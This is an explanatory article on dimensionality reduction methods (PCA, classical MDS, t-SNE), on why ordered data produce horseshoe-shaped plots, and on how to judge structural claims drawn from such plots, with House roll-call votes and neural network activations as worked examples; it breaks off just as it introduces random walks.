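# Horseshoe shapes in low-dimensional plots, and what t-SNE pictures of neural networks can show

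## From activations to a two-dimensional plot

Dimensionality reduction methods replace many measurements per item with a few, usually two, so that the items can be plotted on a page. Biologists use them to compare cells by the genes they express, and political scientists use them to compare legislators by their votes. Researchers who study neural networks record the numbers a network computes for each input, reduce them to two coordinates, and look for structure in the plot, such as months arranged in a ring or different kinds of images in separate clusters.

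Some of those shapes reflect how the network represents its inputs, while others appear almost whenever someone applies the method to data with a few weak properties. The best-known example of the second kind is the horseshoe, a U-shaped or arched curve. Psychologists call it the Guttman effect, and archaeologists and ecologists had seen it long before anyone plotted a language model. *Horseshoes in Multidimensional Scaling and Local Kernel Methods* (Diaconis, Goel and Holmes, 2008) showed that a hidden ordering of the data produces it when only the short distances are reliable. To judge a published plot, a reader needs to know how the plotting method works and what the authors infer from the picture.

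### Activations as points

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers from the list it receives, and the new list is called the layer's activation for that input. An activation has hundreds or thousands of entries. The input to an image classifier is a picture, and the input to a language model is usually a word or piece of a word, processed in the context of the text before it.

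Two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, three fix a point in a room, and 768 fix a point in a space of 768 dimensions. Nobody can picture such a space, but the Euclidean distance between two points is still the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their coordinates. When two activations lie close together, the layer has computed nearly the same numbers for both inputs. A researcher with n inputs and p numbers per activation has a table X with n rows and p columns, and the methods below start either from that table or from the distances between its rows.

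Many studies average activations before plotting them. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked a language model questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, then averaged the activations for all questions with the same answer. This left seven points, one for each day of the week. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) averaged activations by the nesting depth of brackets and the size of numbers, among other things. They warn that the averages can fall neatly along a line while the individual activations scatter far from it, a caution that applies to every plot of averages.

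Going down to two dimensions always has a price. In ten dimensions, as van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, point out, eleven points can all lie at the same distance from one another. In the plane only three can. Any flat picture of those eleven points gets most of the distances wrong, and the methods differ in which distances they sacrifice. The positions that a method assigns to the points for plotting form a low-dimensional embedding. (Machine-learning papers also use "embedding" for the list of numbers a model learns for a word; a less ambiguous name for that list is word vector.)

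### Eigenvectors and principal component analysis

Two of the three methods below use eigenvectors. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and multiplying a square matrix by an arrow (a vector) gives another arrow. Most arrows change direction, but a few stay on the same line and change only in length. These are the matrix's eigenvectors, and the factor by which the matrix stretches each one is its eigenvalue.

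The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) sends the arrow (1, 0) to (2, 1), which points in a different direction. It sends (1, 1) to (3, 3), which points in the same direction and is three times as long, so (1, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 3. It leaves (1, −1) unchanged, so (1, −1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1. These two eigenvectors are at right angles. Every symmetric matrix, meaning one whose entries mirror each other across the diagonal, has a full set of eigenvectors at right angles to one another.

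Principal component analysis (PCA) applies this to the covariance matrix of the data, which has one row and one column per measurement. The diagonal entries are the variances of the measurements, and the other entries show how strongly each pair rises and falls together. If the small matrix above is the covariance matrix of two measurements, the data points form a slanted oval cloud whose long axis runs along (1, 1). The variance is 3 along that axis and 1 across it, so the first direction accounts for three quarters of the total variance.

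The procedure is the same for real activations, except that the table is bigger. The researcher subtracts the mean of each column, computes the covariance matrix, finds its eigenvectors, sorts them by eigenvalue, and plots each point by its coordinates along the first two. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, a review by de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025), explains that this keeps the most variance of any linear projection to two dimensions. The method dates from the early twentieth century. The earliest two-dimensional PCA plot the reviewers could find is from 1960 and shows the shell measurements of 48 turtles.

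The share of the variation that a plot of the first two components shows differs widely between datasets. *Multivariate Analysis of Functional Metagenomes*, a paper on methods for gene data, says that more than 95 percent is not unusual. But when de Bodt and colleagues used a language model to turn 485,900 paragraphs of the Simple English Wikipedia into 768-dimensional vectors, the first two components held only 6.6 percent.

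A two-dimensional PCA plot projects the data onto a plane. Projection can shorten the distance between two points but never lengthen it, so points are at least as far apart in the data as they are in the plot. Points that overlap in the plot may still be far apart along a component it omits, such as the third or the fiftieth.

### Classical multidimensional scaling

Sometimes a researcher has no table of measurements, only a table of distances, such as how often each pair of legislators disagreed. Classical multidimensional scaling (classical MDS) turns such a table into coordinates. Let D₂ be the n × n matrix of squared distances. Diaconis and colleagues describe the procedure in three steps.

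1. Double-centre the squared distances: S = −½ H D₂ H, where H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ. Here I is the identity matrix and 1 is a column of ones.
2. Diagonalise S, that is, find its eigenvectors and eigenvalues: S = UΛUᵀ. The columns of U are the eigenvectors, each of length one, and the diagonal of Λ holds the eigenvalues, largest first.
3. Multiply each eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue. The first two scaled eigenvectors are the horizontal and vertical coordinates of the points.

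The first step looks arbitrary until one expands a squared distance. For points xᵢ and xⱼ,

‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² = ‖xᵢ‖² + ‖xⱼ‖² − 2 xᵢ·xⱼ.

The last term contains the dot product xᵢ·xⱼ, which depends on the lengths of xᵢ and xⱼ and the angle between them. A complete set of dot products fixes the arrangement of the points up to rotation and reflection. Of the other two terms, ‖xᵢ‖² is constant along row i of the matrix and ‖xⱼ‖² is constant down column j. Multiplying by H on both sides subtracts the mean of every row and every column, which removes both terms. If the points are centred on the origin, only −2 times the dot products remains, and multiplying by −½ gives S = XXᵀ, the matrix of all dot products.

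The calculation is short enough to do by hand for three points in a row, one unit apart. The squared distances are 1 between neighbours and 4 between the ends, so D₂ has rows (0, 1, 4), (1, 0, 1) and (4, 1, 0). Double-centring gives S with rows (1, 0, −1), (0, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 1). Its only non-zero eigenvalue is 2, with eigenvector (1, 0, −1)/√2. Multiplying this eigenvector by √2, the square root of the eigenvalue, gives the coordinates 1, 0 and −1, which recover the original spacing. The second coordinate is zero for all three points because one dimension is enough to reproduce exact distances along a straight line.

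For Euclidean distances, classical MDS and PCA give the same picture, though they start from different matrices. PCA uses the eigenvectors of XᵀX, which has one row per measurement and, for centred data, is the covariance matrix up to a constant factor. Classical MDS uses those of XXᵀ, which has one row per data point. Let u be an eigenvector of XXᵀ of length one, so that XXᵀu = λu with λ > 0. Multiplying both sides by Xᵀ gives XᵀX(Xᵀu) = λ(Xᵀu), so Xᵀu is an eigenvector of XᵀX with the same eigenvalue. Scaling it to length one gives v = Xᵀu/√λ, and the coordinates of the data along v are Xv = √λ u, the same numbers as in step 3. Unless two eigenvalues are equal, the two plots can differ only by flipped axes.

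The agreement requires Euclidean distances. Counts of disagreements, or distances transformed to compress the large ones, may not exactly match the distances between any set of points in Euclidean space. S can then have negative eigenvalues, which have no real square roots. Researchers still run the three steps and keep the largest positive eigenvalues, but the plot is an approximation whose shape depends partly on how they defined distance.

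### t-SNE

PCA and classical MDS give most weight to large distances. This works poorly when the large distances are all similar, as they tend to be in high dimensions. t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding (t-SNE), which van der Maaten and Hinton introduced in 2008, instead prioritises keeping near neighbours close together. In the Wikipedia example of de Bodt and colleagues, PCA produced a fuzzy cloud with no useful structure, while t-SNE separated the same paragraphs into many clusters that matched topics such as video games and mathematics.

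The algorithm first converts distances in the data into probabilities. For each point xᵢ it centres a bell curve, a Gaussian of width σᵢ, on that point and computes how likely xᵢ would be to pick xⱼ as a neighbour:

p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²), with the sum over all k other than i.

The width σᵢ differs from point to point. The user chooses one number, the perplexity, and the program searches for the σᵢ at which 2 to the power H equals that number, where H = −Σⱼ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i) is the entropy of the probabilities around xᵢ. Perplexity is an effective count of neighbours, so a point that spreads its probability evenly over 30 others has perplexity 30. The width is small in crowded regions and large in sparse ones, which gives every point about the same number of neighbours. Van der Maaten and Hinton give 5 to 50 as typical values, and most current programs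 use 30 by default. The program then averages p(j|i) and p(i|j) and divides by n, giving pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n, which guarantees that an outlier has some influence on the result.

The points yᵢ in the plot get similarities of their own, from a different curve:

qᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ / Σ wₖₗ, where wᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²) and the sum runs over all pairs.

This curve is a Student t-distribution with one degree of freedom, which gives t-SNE its "t". It falls off far more slowly than a Gaussian. Ignoring the normalising sums, the Gaussian exp(−d²) drops to one half at a distance of 0.83 and to one hundredth at 2.1, while the t-distribution reaches these values at 1 and about 10. Close neighbours therefore stay close in the plot, while moderately distant points move much farther apart. Van der Maaten and Hinton chose this curve to solve what they call the crowding problem. A disc has much less room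 at moderate distances from its centre than a ten-dimensional ball, so if the plot also used Gaussian similarities, the points would crowd together in the middle.

It remains to move the yᵢ until the two sets of similarities match. t-SNE measures the mismatch by the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ),

and lowers it step by step by gradient descent. The measure is lopsided. A pair with p = 0.1 and q = 0.01, neighbours that the plot has torn apart, adds 0.23 to the sum. A pair with the values reversed, strangers that the plot has pushed together, adds nothing and even takes off 0.02. It does harm only indirectly, since the q's sum to one and this pair uses up probability that others need. The objective therefore punishes separated neighbours heavily and false neighbours lightly.

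The gradient shows how the plot takes shape:

∂KL/∂yᵢ = 4 Σⱼ pᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ (yᵢ − yⱼ) − 4 Σⱼ qᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ (yᵢ − yⱼ).

Each step moves yᵢ against the gradient, so the first sum pulls it towards its neighbours in the data and the second pushes it away from every other point in the plot. For most pairs pᵢⱼ is practically zero, which leaves only the push, so it makes almost no difference whether two far-apart groups were ten or a hundred units apart in the data. Böhm, Berens and Kobak (2020), in *Attraction-Repulsion Spectrum in Neighbor Embeddings*, showed that exact distances matter little even between nearby points. They replaced the Gaussian probabilities for images of handwritten digits with a yes or no, according to whether one image was among the 15 nearest neighbours of the other, and obtained nearly the same plot. They also varied the balance of the two forces and found that more attraction gave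 better pictures of continuous shapes, while more repulsion gave better pictures of separate clusters.

Early exaggeration temporarily changes that balance by multiplying the attraction by a constant at the start of the run. Neighbouring points gather into tight clumps, which can slide past one another before the layout settles. The original paper used a factor of 4 for the first 50 steps, and current programs use 12 for the first 250. Afterwards the factor returns to 1. Li and Mossel (2026) explain in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* that early exaggeration leaves the objective unchanged and affects only where the descent ends and how fast it gets there. The objective has many local minima, arrangements that no small move improves, so two runs from different random starts can give different plots. Kobak and Berens (2019) recommend in *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics*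 starting from the PCA plot, since a naive run often misrepresents the large-scale layout. Users also commonly run PCA before t-SNE to cut the data to 30 or 50 dimensions and suppress noise, so a t-SNE plot may depend on PCA in two ways.

UMAP, a newer method that many researchers use instead of t-SNE, also pulls neighbours together and pushes other points apart. To save computation, it calculates only a random sample of the pushes. Böhm and colleagues found that this weakens the repulsion, so UMAP plots of the digit images look like t-SNE plots made with attraction about four times as strong.

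None of these methods is best on both of the measures that de Bodt and colleagues compared on four data sets. t-SNE preserved the most of each point's ten nearest neighbours, while PCA and MDS produced plots whose distances most closely tracked distances in the data.

### Four claims about a shape

A structural claim is a statement about the original high-dimensional data, or about how the network uses that data. Authors use plots to support four such claims, and often switch between them within a paragraph.

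The weakest claim is that the points have an order. Each point has a latent, or unobserved, position on a line, and these positions govern how similar any two points are, as political leaning might for legislators. A known quantity from outside the plot supports this claim if it rises along the supposed order. An order can also be present when no plot shows it. Bassi and Tomar could estimate the size of a number from a model's activations with a simple linear formula, yet the PCA projection of the averaged activations showed no clear progression from small to large.

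The claim that the points lie on a curved shape is about geometry. Such a shape is usually called a manifold, meaning a smooth curve or surface near which the high-dimensional points lie. Order does not imply curvature, since points along a straight line can also be in order. A ring is curved but has no first or last point. The bend has to exist in the original space, and showing that it does requires measurements in that space and a comparison with null data, which lack the claimed structure but go through the same method.

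Points form separate groups only if the full-dimensional data has few or no points between them, and white space in a t-SNE plot is poor evidence of such gaps. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) prove in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that strongly separated groups and barely separated groups can produce the same plot. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025), a review of published practice, found that researchers also commonly misread plots by interpreting the distances between clusters when the method does not preserve those distances.

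The most ambitious claim is that the network computes with the shape. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) makes this claim about a language model that predicts where to break a line of text. It says the model represents its counts along a rippling curve, and that the model's components transform the curve to do the calculation. Even an accurate plot of activations can't establish this, because later parts of the network may not use the pattern it shows. To test the claim, researchers change part of an activation and check whether the output changes as the claim predicts. Wurgaft and colleagues do this by replacing an activation with successive points along a fitted curve, then with points along the straight line between the curve's ends, and comparing the model's outputs along the two paths.

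## Votes in the US House of Representatives: how an ordering becomes a horseshoe

Archaeologists encountered the horseshoe when they tried to put graves in order of age, a task they call seriation. In 1899 the Egyptologist Flinders Petrie tried to order 900 graves by comparing their contents. Before computers, archaeologists did this by shuffling the rows of a table until the entries for each type of object were as close together as possible. They later used multidimensional scaling, but it often placed the graves along a parabola, as *Seriation* (2017), a chapter in a textbook on archaeological statistics, recounts. The statistician David Kendall's program HORSHU, from the early 1970s, read the order of the graves along this curve. Kendall also explained why the curve appears. Most measures of distance between graves reach their maximum when two graves have no type of object in common, so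 two such graves get the same distance whether they are one century apart or five.

De Leeuw (2008), in *A Horseshoe for Multidimensional Scaling*, traces the psychological version of the horseshoe to Louis Guttman. Guttman studied questionnaires on which anyone who accepts a strong statement also accepts every milder one, so the answers put the respondents in a single order. In 1950 he proved that correspondence analysis, a relative of PCA for tables of counts, still represents such data with curved dimensions. French statisticians named the effect after him.

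Ecologists ran into the curve constantly, because species replace one another along gradients such as altitude or wetness. A plant that thrives at one height dwindles above and below it, so two distant sites on a slope may share no species at all. Diaconis and colleagues mention a 1991 survey of Belgium, in squares ten kilometres across, whose authors reported "an extraordinary horseshoe effect" that closely followed altitude. (Some ecologists keep the word "horseshoe" for curves whose ends turn towards each other and call the milder form an arch.)

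Many ecologists regarded the curve as a fault to fix. In 1980 Hill and Gauch introduced detrended correspondence analysis. Michael Palmer describes it in *Detrended Correspondence Analysis*, a page of his guide to such methods. The program cuts the first axis into segments and shifts the points in each segment up or down until their second coordinates average zero. It repeats this with the borders in different places, so the result depends less on where the cuts fall. Then it stretches and squeezes the axis until a given distance anywhere along it represents the same amount of change in species.

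Critics compared detrending to taking a sledgehammer to the data. Wartenberg, Ferson and Rohlf argued in 1987 that it was no better than the older methods and perhaps worse, and they advised ecologists to publish the arch as it was. Detrending removes any trend linking the second axis to the first, whatever its cause, so it can remove a real environmental effect along with the arch. *LMdist*, a more recent proposal, corrects the distances used to make the plot instead of the plot itself.

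### Five points on a line

A very small example is enough to produce the shape. Take five points at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a line. From the exact distances, classical MDS returns the coordinates 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, with a single non-zero eigenvalue of 10. Now suppose that the measuring instrument registers nothing above 2. Every distance of 3 or 4 enters the table as a 2, and the squared distances become

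(0, 1, 4, 4, 4)
(1, 0, 1, 4, 4)
(4, 1, 0, 1, 4)
(4, 4, 1, 0, 1)
(4, 4, 4, 1, 0).

Double-centring this table gives a matrix with eigenvalues 3.5, 2.17, 0.5, 0 and −0.57. The eigenvector for 3.5 is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5, −0.5), and the eigenvector for 2.17 is (0.49, −0.14, −0.70, −0.14, 0.49). Multiplying each eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue gives the plot positions in the last column below. The column before it shows the positions for a gentler cap of 3.

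| True position | Exact distances | Capped at 3 | Capped at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 0) | (1.55, 0.79) | (0.94, 0.72) |
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1.14, −0.53) | (0.94, −0.20) |
| 2 | (0, 0) | (0, −0.53) | (0, −1.03) |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | (−1.14, −0.53) | (−0.94, −0.20) |
| 4 | (−2, 0) | (−1.55, 0.79) | (−0.94, 0.72) |

The five points now form a U, and following it from tip to tip gives their correct order. In the capped table, points 2, 3 and 4 are all exactly 2 away from point 0. A line has only two places at that distance, one on each side of point 0, but a plane has a whole circle of them, and the three points can spread out along it with their neighbours about 1 apart. The same holds for points 0, 1 and 2 around point 4, and the U roughly satisfies both sets of distances. In the plot, points 2, 3 and 4 lie 1.98, 2.09 and 1.87 from point 0. The negative eigenvalue shows that the fit can't be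 exact.

A lower cap makes a stronger bend. The second eigenvalue is 28 percent of the first when the cap is 3, and 62 percent when it is 2. *Horseshoes in multi-dimensional scaling* (2024), an interactive demonstration in the programming language R, produces the same effect with 41 points on a straight line in 24 dimensions. It levels off large distances gradually instead of using a hard cap, and the line still becomes a horseshoe, which bends further as the levelling gets stronger.

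### 401 members, 669 votes

The House of Representatives has 435 members and held 671 roll calls in 2005. Diaconis and colleagues left out the first two, a call of the House by states and the election of the Speaker. They kept the members who had voted on at least 90 percent of the remaining 669, which left 220 Republicans, 180 Democrats and one independent, Bernie Sanders of Vermont. This rule excluded the Speaker, Dennis Hastert, who by custom voted only when his vote would decide the outcome.

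They coded a yea as ½, a nay as −½ and an absence as 0, and defined the distance d between two members as the average absolute difference between their votes. This is the share of roll calls on which the two disagreed, counting a vote that only one of them attended as half a disagreement.

They trusted this distance most when it was small. Two members who differ on 5 percent of votes are plainly alike, while it may mean little whether two opponents differ on 60 percent or 70. They therefore replaced d with

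P = 1 − exp(−d),

which hardly changes small distances and compresses large ones. A distance of 0.05 becomes 0.049, a distance of 0.5 becomes 0.39, and total disagreement, a distance of 1, becomes 0.63.

Then they ran classical MDS and plotted the first three coordinates. The members fell into two separate horseshoes, and colouring the points by party showed that one was Democratic and the other Republican. PCA on the untransformed table of votes gave a similar picture. De Leeuw reports that he and a colleague had analysed Senate roll calls by a different method and also found two separate horseshoes, one for each party.

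To explain the shape, Diaconis and colleagues built a simple model of voting. Every member has a position between 0 and 1 on a line from left to right. Every bill has a cut-point on the same line, and members to its left vote one way while members to its right vote the other. If cut-points are equally likely to fall anywhere on the line, the chance that a bill divides two members equals the distance between them. Members at 0.30 and 0.35 disagree on about 5 percent of bills, and members at 0.1 and 0.9 disagree on about 80 percent.

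With enough bills, the share of disagreements therefore recovers distances along the line. For 401 members and 669 votes, the paper's error bound implies a probability of about 90 percent that all 80,200 pairwise distances are within about 0.10 of their true values.

The compression here is milder than the hard cap that bent the line of five points, and most of the bend comes from how votes add up. Each member's record can be treated as a point in a space of 669 dimensions, one per roll call. Two records that differ on k votes have a squared Euclidean distance of k. In the voting model, doubling the political distance between two members doubles the number of disagreements, so it also doubles the squared distance between their records. If the records lay along a straight line, the squared distance would quadruple. Each step from the leftmost member to the rightmost changes votes that no earlier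 step changed, so it is at right angles to all the earlier steps. The records therefore follow a bent path even before any distances are transformed, which is why PCA on the raw votes also showed horseshoes.

### From an exponential to a sine and a cosine

The model is simple enough to solve exactly when the members are many and evenly spaced. Let x and y be two positions between 0 and 1, and let P(x, y) = 1 − exp(−|x − y|) take the place of the squared distances in classical MDS. Double-centring and multiplying by −½ gives

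K(x, y) = ½ (e^(−|x−y|) − r(x) − r(y) + m),

where r(x) = 2 − e^(−x) − e^(−(1−x)) is the average of e^(−|x−y|) over all y, and m = 2/e is the overall average. A function like K, which assigns a number to every pair of positions, is called a kernel. It replaces the matrix, and the eigenvectors become eigenfunctions f, which satisfy

∫ K(x, y) f(y) dy = λ f(x), with the integral running from 0 to 1.

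Three steps lead to the solutions.

1. Simplify the integral. The constant function has eigenvalue 0, so every eigenfunction with a non-zero eigenvalue is at right angles to it and averages zero. The terms −r(x) and m then contribute nothing, and −r(y) contributes the same number c at every x. This leaves λf(x) = g(x) + c, where g(x) = ½ ∫ e^(−|x−y|) f(y) dy.
2. Differentiate twice. Except at x = y, the function e^(−|x−y|) is its own second derivative. At x = y it has a sharp peak, where its slope jumps from 1 to −1, and this contributes −f(x). Hence g″ = g − f. Substituting g = λf − c gives f″ = −a²f − c/λ, with a² = (1 − λ)/λ. This is the equation of a steady oscillation. Its solutions are sines and cosines of a(x − ½), plus a constant, and λ = 1/(1 + a²).
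3. Use the ends of the interval to find a. At x = 1 every other member is to the left, so g′(1) = −g(1). For a sine, c is zero by symmetry and the condition becomes f′(1) = −f(1), or a cot(a/2) = −1. For a cosine, c = 2g(1), and the condition becomes f′(1) = −f(1)/3, or tan(a/2) = a/(2 + 3a²).

The smallest positive solutions are a = 3.67 for the sine and a = 6.39 for the cosine. A slow wave has a small a and therefore a large eigenvalue, so these two come first:

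f₁(x) = sin(3.67(x − ½)), with λ₁ ≈ 0.07,

f₂(x) = cos(6.39(x − ½)) + 0.02, with λ₂ ≈ 0.02.

At positions 0, ¼, ½, ¾ and 1, the sine is −0.97, −0.79, 0, 0.79 and 0.97, and the second function is −0.98, −0.01, 1.02, −0.01 and −0.98. Plotting the second function against the sine gives an arch. An eigenvector multiplied by −1 is still an eigenvector, so an arch and a U are the same result. Random walks have a closely related kernel and produce the same kind of waves.

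Diaconis and colleagues point out that the second coordinate in their model is not a quadratic function of the first, although some writers describe the horseshoe as a parabola. The sine in the first coordinate reaches its maximum at x = 0.93 and then falls slightly, so the ends of the curve turn inwards and a vertical line near either end crosses the curve twice. The most extreme members therefore sit a little inside the horizontal limits of the plot. Sorting members by the first coordinate alone puts the last few in the wrong order, so the member at x = 1 lands beside the one at x = 0.86.

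The second coordinate's share of the variance is also misleading. The eigenvalues of K add up to 0.132, so the sine accounts for 52 percent of the variance and the cosine for another 18 percent. An analyst who saw those figures for a real legislature might well report two political dimensions, although the model has only one.

The theorem strictly concerns the limit of infinitely many members. Its bound on the error in the eigenvalues shrinks only as one over the square root of the number of members, and for 401 members the bound is still larger than the eigenvalues.

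### Two parties, two curves

Placing all members on a single line gives one horseshoe. For the House, Diaconis and colleagues gave each party its own line and set the distance P to 1 for every pair of members from different parties. Two members of the same party are never more than 0.63 apart. This model has three leading eigenfunctions.

- The first, with eigenvalue 0.37, equals cos(1.3(x − ½)) for Democrats and the same expression with a minus sign for Republicans. It separates the parties.
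- The second, with eigenvalue 0.069, is the sine from the single-party model for Democrats and zero for every Republican.
- The third, also with eigenvalue 0.069, is the same sine for Republicans and zero for every Democrat.

In three dimensions each party lies on its own curve, and the two curves lie in perpendicular planes. The bend comes from the first eigenfunction, whose size is 1 in the middle of a party and about 0.8 at both ends. Each curve therefore bends towards the opposing party by the same amount at its moderate and hard-line ends, although nothing in the model makes hard-liners more sympathetic to the other side.

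The real votes had leading eigenvalues of 0.132, 0.0076 and 0.0063. As in the model, one is large, and the other two are small and nearly equal. But the largest is 17 times the next one in the data and only 5 times in the model, probably because the model lets the two ends of a party disagree on every vote. Real parties are more cohesive, which makes the two small eigenvalues smaller.

The researchers also compared the eigenvectors themselves with the theory. They split the members by the sign of the first eigenvector, sorted each party by the eigenvector that varies within it, and found curves much like the theoretical ones. The votes of 2004 gave a similar result. The rising curves alone prove little, because sorting makes any list of numbers rise. A better test is to follow one member's disagreements with the others along the whole order. Disagreements with the member ranked first increased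 from one end to the other, and disagreements with the member ranked last decreased, as they should if the order is real.

### A shorter argument

De Leeuw derived the horseshoe without taking a limit, using a property that the similarity matrix shares with many other matrices. Let A be the matrix with entries ρ^|i−j| for some ρ between 0 and 1, so that similarity falls by the same factor with each step along the order. This is the exponential kernel for a finite number of members.

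A is totally positive, which here means that every square block formed by picking any rows and an equal number of columns has a determinant of zero or more. For blocks of two rows and two columns, this means that if member i is to the left of j, and member k is to the left of l, then the similarity of i and k times the similarity of j and l is at least as large as the similarity of i and l times the similarity of j and k.

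Gantmacher and Krein published the relevant theorem in the 1940s. If one lists the eigenvectors of such a matrix from the largest eigenvalue down, the first never changes sign, the second changes sign once, the third twice, and so on. Three members with ρ = ½ illustrate it. The matrix has rows (1, ½, ¼), (½, 1, ½) and (¼, ½, 1), and its eigenvectors, up to length, are

(1, 1.19, 1), with eigenvalue 1.84,
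(1, 0, −1), with eigenvalue 0.75,
(1, −1.69, 1), with eigenvalue 0.41.

Plotting the eigenvector that changes sign once on the horizontal axis and the one that changes sign twice on the vertical axis puts the members at (1, 1), (0, −1.69) and (−1, 1), which form a U.

But MDS uses the centred matrix, and centring destroys total positivity. De Leeuw therefore relies on a symmetry. Reversing the order of the members leaves A unchanged, so each eigenvector either stays the same under reversal or changes sign. Centring preserves this symmetry and does not alter the eigenvectors that change sign. In the example, (1, 0, −1) keeps its eigenvalue of 0.75, while (1, −1.69, 1) becomes (1, −2, 1) with an eigenvalue of 0.42. Centring removes the all-positive eigenvector, but plotting the other two against each other still gives a U.

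Diaconis and colleagues summarise the result as a first eigenvector that rises and a second with a single peak, and plotting such a pair always gives a horseshoe. (This is not quite true of their own kernel, since the sine starts to fall at 0.93.) They suggest that this may be why horseshoes are so common. The argument does not require an exponential kernel. De Leeuw notes that a bell-shaped similarity, exp(−(xᵢ − xⱼ)²), is also totally positive, even when the points are unevenly spaced. A researcher can therefore infer very little from a horseshoe about exactly how similarity declines along the order.

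### What the bend means

In the voting model, the second coordinate of the horseshoe is a function of members' left-right position, so it adds no information about them. An analyst could still easily give it a political name, such as "moderation" or "hostility to the establishment", because members in the middle of the order are at one extreme of it and members at both ends are at the other.

The distance between the tips can also mislead. De Leeuw cites a study from 1967 in which the political horseshoe folded so far that it became an ellipse, with the extreme left and the extreme right meeting. Such a plot can't confirm commentators' long-standing claim that the two extremes resemble each other, because the five capped points show the same tendency without any such resemblance. In their plot, point 0 is 1.87 from point 4 and 2.09 from point 3, so the two ends appear closer together than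 points 0 and 3, which are really nearer.

The curve is a correct result of the calculation. Morton, Toran and colleagues (2017) show this in *Uncovering the Horseshoe Effect in Microbial Analyses* with an artificial table of bacteria. Each sample contains ten species, and each new sample gains one species and loses one. The Euclidean distance between samples grows until they are ten steps apart and have no species in common, and then it stops growing. Samples with these distances cannot lie along a straight line in the original space, so a faithful projection has to show a curve. The bend is a fact about the table of species or votes, and the only mistake is to read it as a fact about soil or politics.

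As a further test, they designed a distance that does not level off, and the horseshoes in two real datasets disappeared. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because to calculate the new distance they first had to sort the samples by the quantity that was supposed to explain the curve, so the order was already in the input.

Curves can also appear when species or votes do not replace one another along a line. Podani and Miklos (2002), in *Resemblance coefficients and the horseshoe effect in principal coordinates analysis*, tried many measures of distance on different kinds of ecological data, using what is in effect classical MDS. When species rise and fall along a long gradient, a horseshoe or arch always appears. But several popular measures also produced arches from perfectly linear data, and sites that differed only in their number of species could give a horseshoe. They concluded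 that the shape of a plot is not enough to identify its cause, since very different data can lead to similar curves, and even to circles.

### Checking the order against other rankings

Because the horseshoe shape alone can't identify its cause, Diaconis and colleagues compared the House plot with ratings from Americans for Democratic Action (ADA), a liberal advocacy group. Each year ADA picks the 20 votes it considers most important and gives every member a Liberal Quotient, the percentage of those votes on which the member took the liberal side. The comparison also shows which end of the order is the left. MDS alone can't determine this, because the signs of any eigenvector can be reversed.

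The two rankings mostly agreed. The exceptions were Republicans with fairly liberal ratings, whom MDS put in two widely separated groups. Mary Bono of California and Gil Gutknecht of Minnesota both had a Liberal Quotient of 15 percent, yet Bono was 248th in the MDS order and Gutknecht 373rd. Each had taken the liberal side on 3 of the 20 votes, with no overlap, so they disagreed on 6, or 30 percent. Two Republicans who never took the liberal side would have agreed on all 20. The rankings can differ because the MDS distance depends on which votes were liberal, while the rating depends only on how many were.

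The magazine National Journal rated members on 107 votes: 41 on economic issues, 42 on social issues and 24 on foreign policy. Its ratings agreed with the MDS order about as well as ADA's did, and the liberal Republicans again fell into two groups. Neither rating showed a similar split among Democrats. These results support reading the Democratic horseshoe as an order from more to less liberal, and support it well. The Republican horseshoe is harder to interpret because two kinds of moderate lie far apart on it, and a single left-right scale does not describe both.

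Both ratings are imperfect tests because they come from the same members' votes in the same year. They are partly independent because other people chose which votes to count and which side was liberal. But if party discipline shaped the voting more than conviction did, it would have shaped the ratings too. A survey of members' opinions, or their votes in a later Congress, would have been a stronger test.

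Legislators also may not always fall into a single order. Schoch and Brandes (2020), in *Legislators' roll-call voting behavior increasingly corresponds to intervals in the political spectrum*, found that a one-dimensional model was sufficient for recent votes in the US Senate, but that this was the exception over the longer history. The House of 2005 may have been an unusually good place to look for a clean horseshoe.

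Even where a single order exists, the plot doesn't show how certain that order is. In *Bayesian Unidimensional Scaling for visualizing uncertainty in high dimensional datasets*, Nguyen and Holmes (2017) dropped the House study's assumption that members are evenly spaced. Their method estimates each item's position between 0 and 1 directly from the original distances, without using the curve. It gives each position a margin of uncertainty, so a reader can tell whether two neighbours in the ranking are distinguishable. They tried it on roll calls and biological data. Like the horseshoe, the method can find an order without showing what the order stands for.

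Archaeologists and biologists can often check an ordering against a better independent measurement than a legislature offers. *Correspondence Analysis of Archeological Abundance Matrices* (2008) describes an excavation on the Norwegian island of Helgøy, where 15 layers of a farm mound contained 19 classes of artefact. The layers fell along a horseshoe, and their order on the curve closely matched their carbon dates, from the fourteenth century to the nineteenth. At Kolomoki, a site in the US state of Georgia, carbon dates again confirmed that the first dimension was time, but there was no horseshoe, and the second dimension reflected real differences, including where on the site the pottery came from. Morton and colleagues could check both of their real datasets against measurements that didn't depend on counting bacteria. Bacteria from 88 soil samples lay along a horseshoe in order of the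 soil's acidity, and bacteria from the skin of 120 dead mice lay along one in order of the time since death.

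## Random walks and training runs: smooth curves from noise

The order of the House members was worth finding, even though the bend in their plot had nothing to do with politics. When data come from a process that unfolds over time, we already know the order, so people interpret the shape of the plot instead. A smooth path looks like purposeful movement, and a turn looks like a moment when something changed.

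A random walk is a good test of these readings because each step is random and independent of earlier ones, so the path has no destination or stages. Yet PCA turns a random walk in thousands of dimensions into a clean parabola, and plots of some later components show loops.

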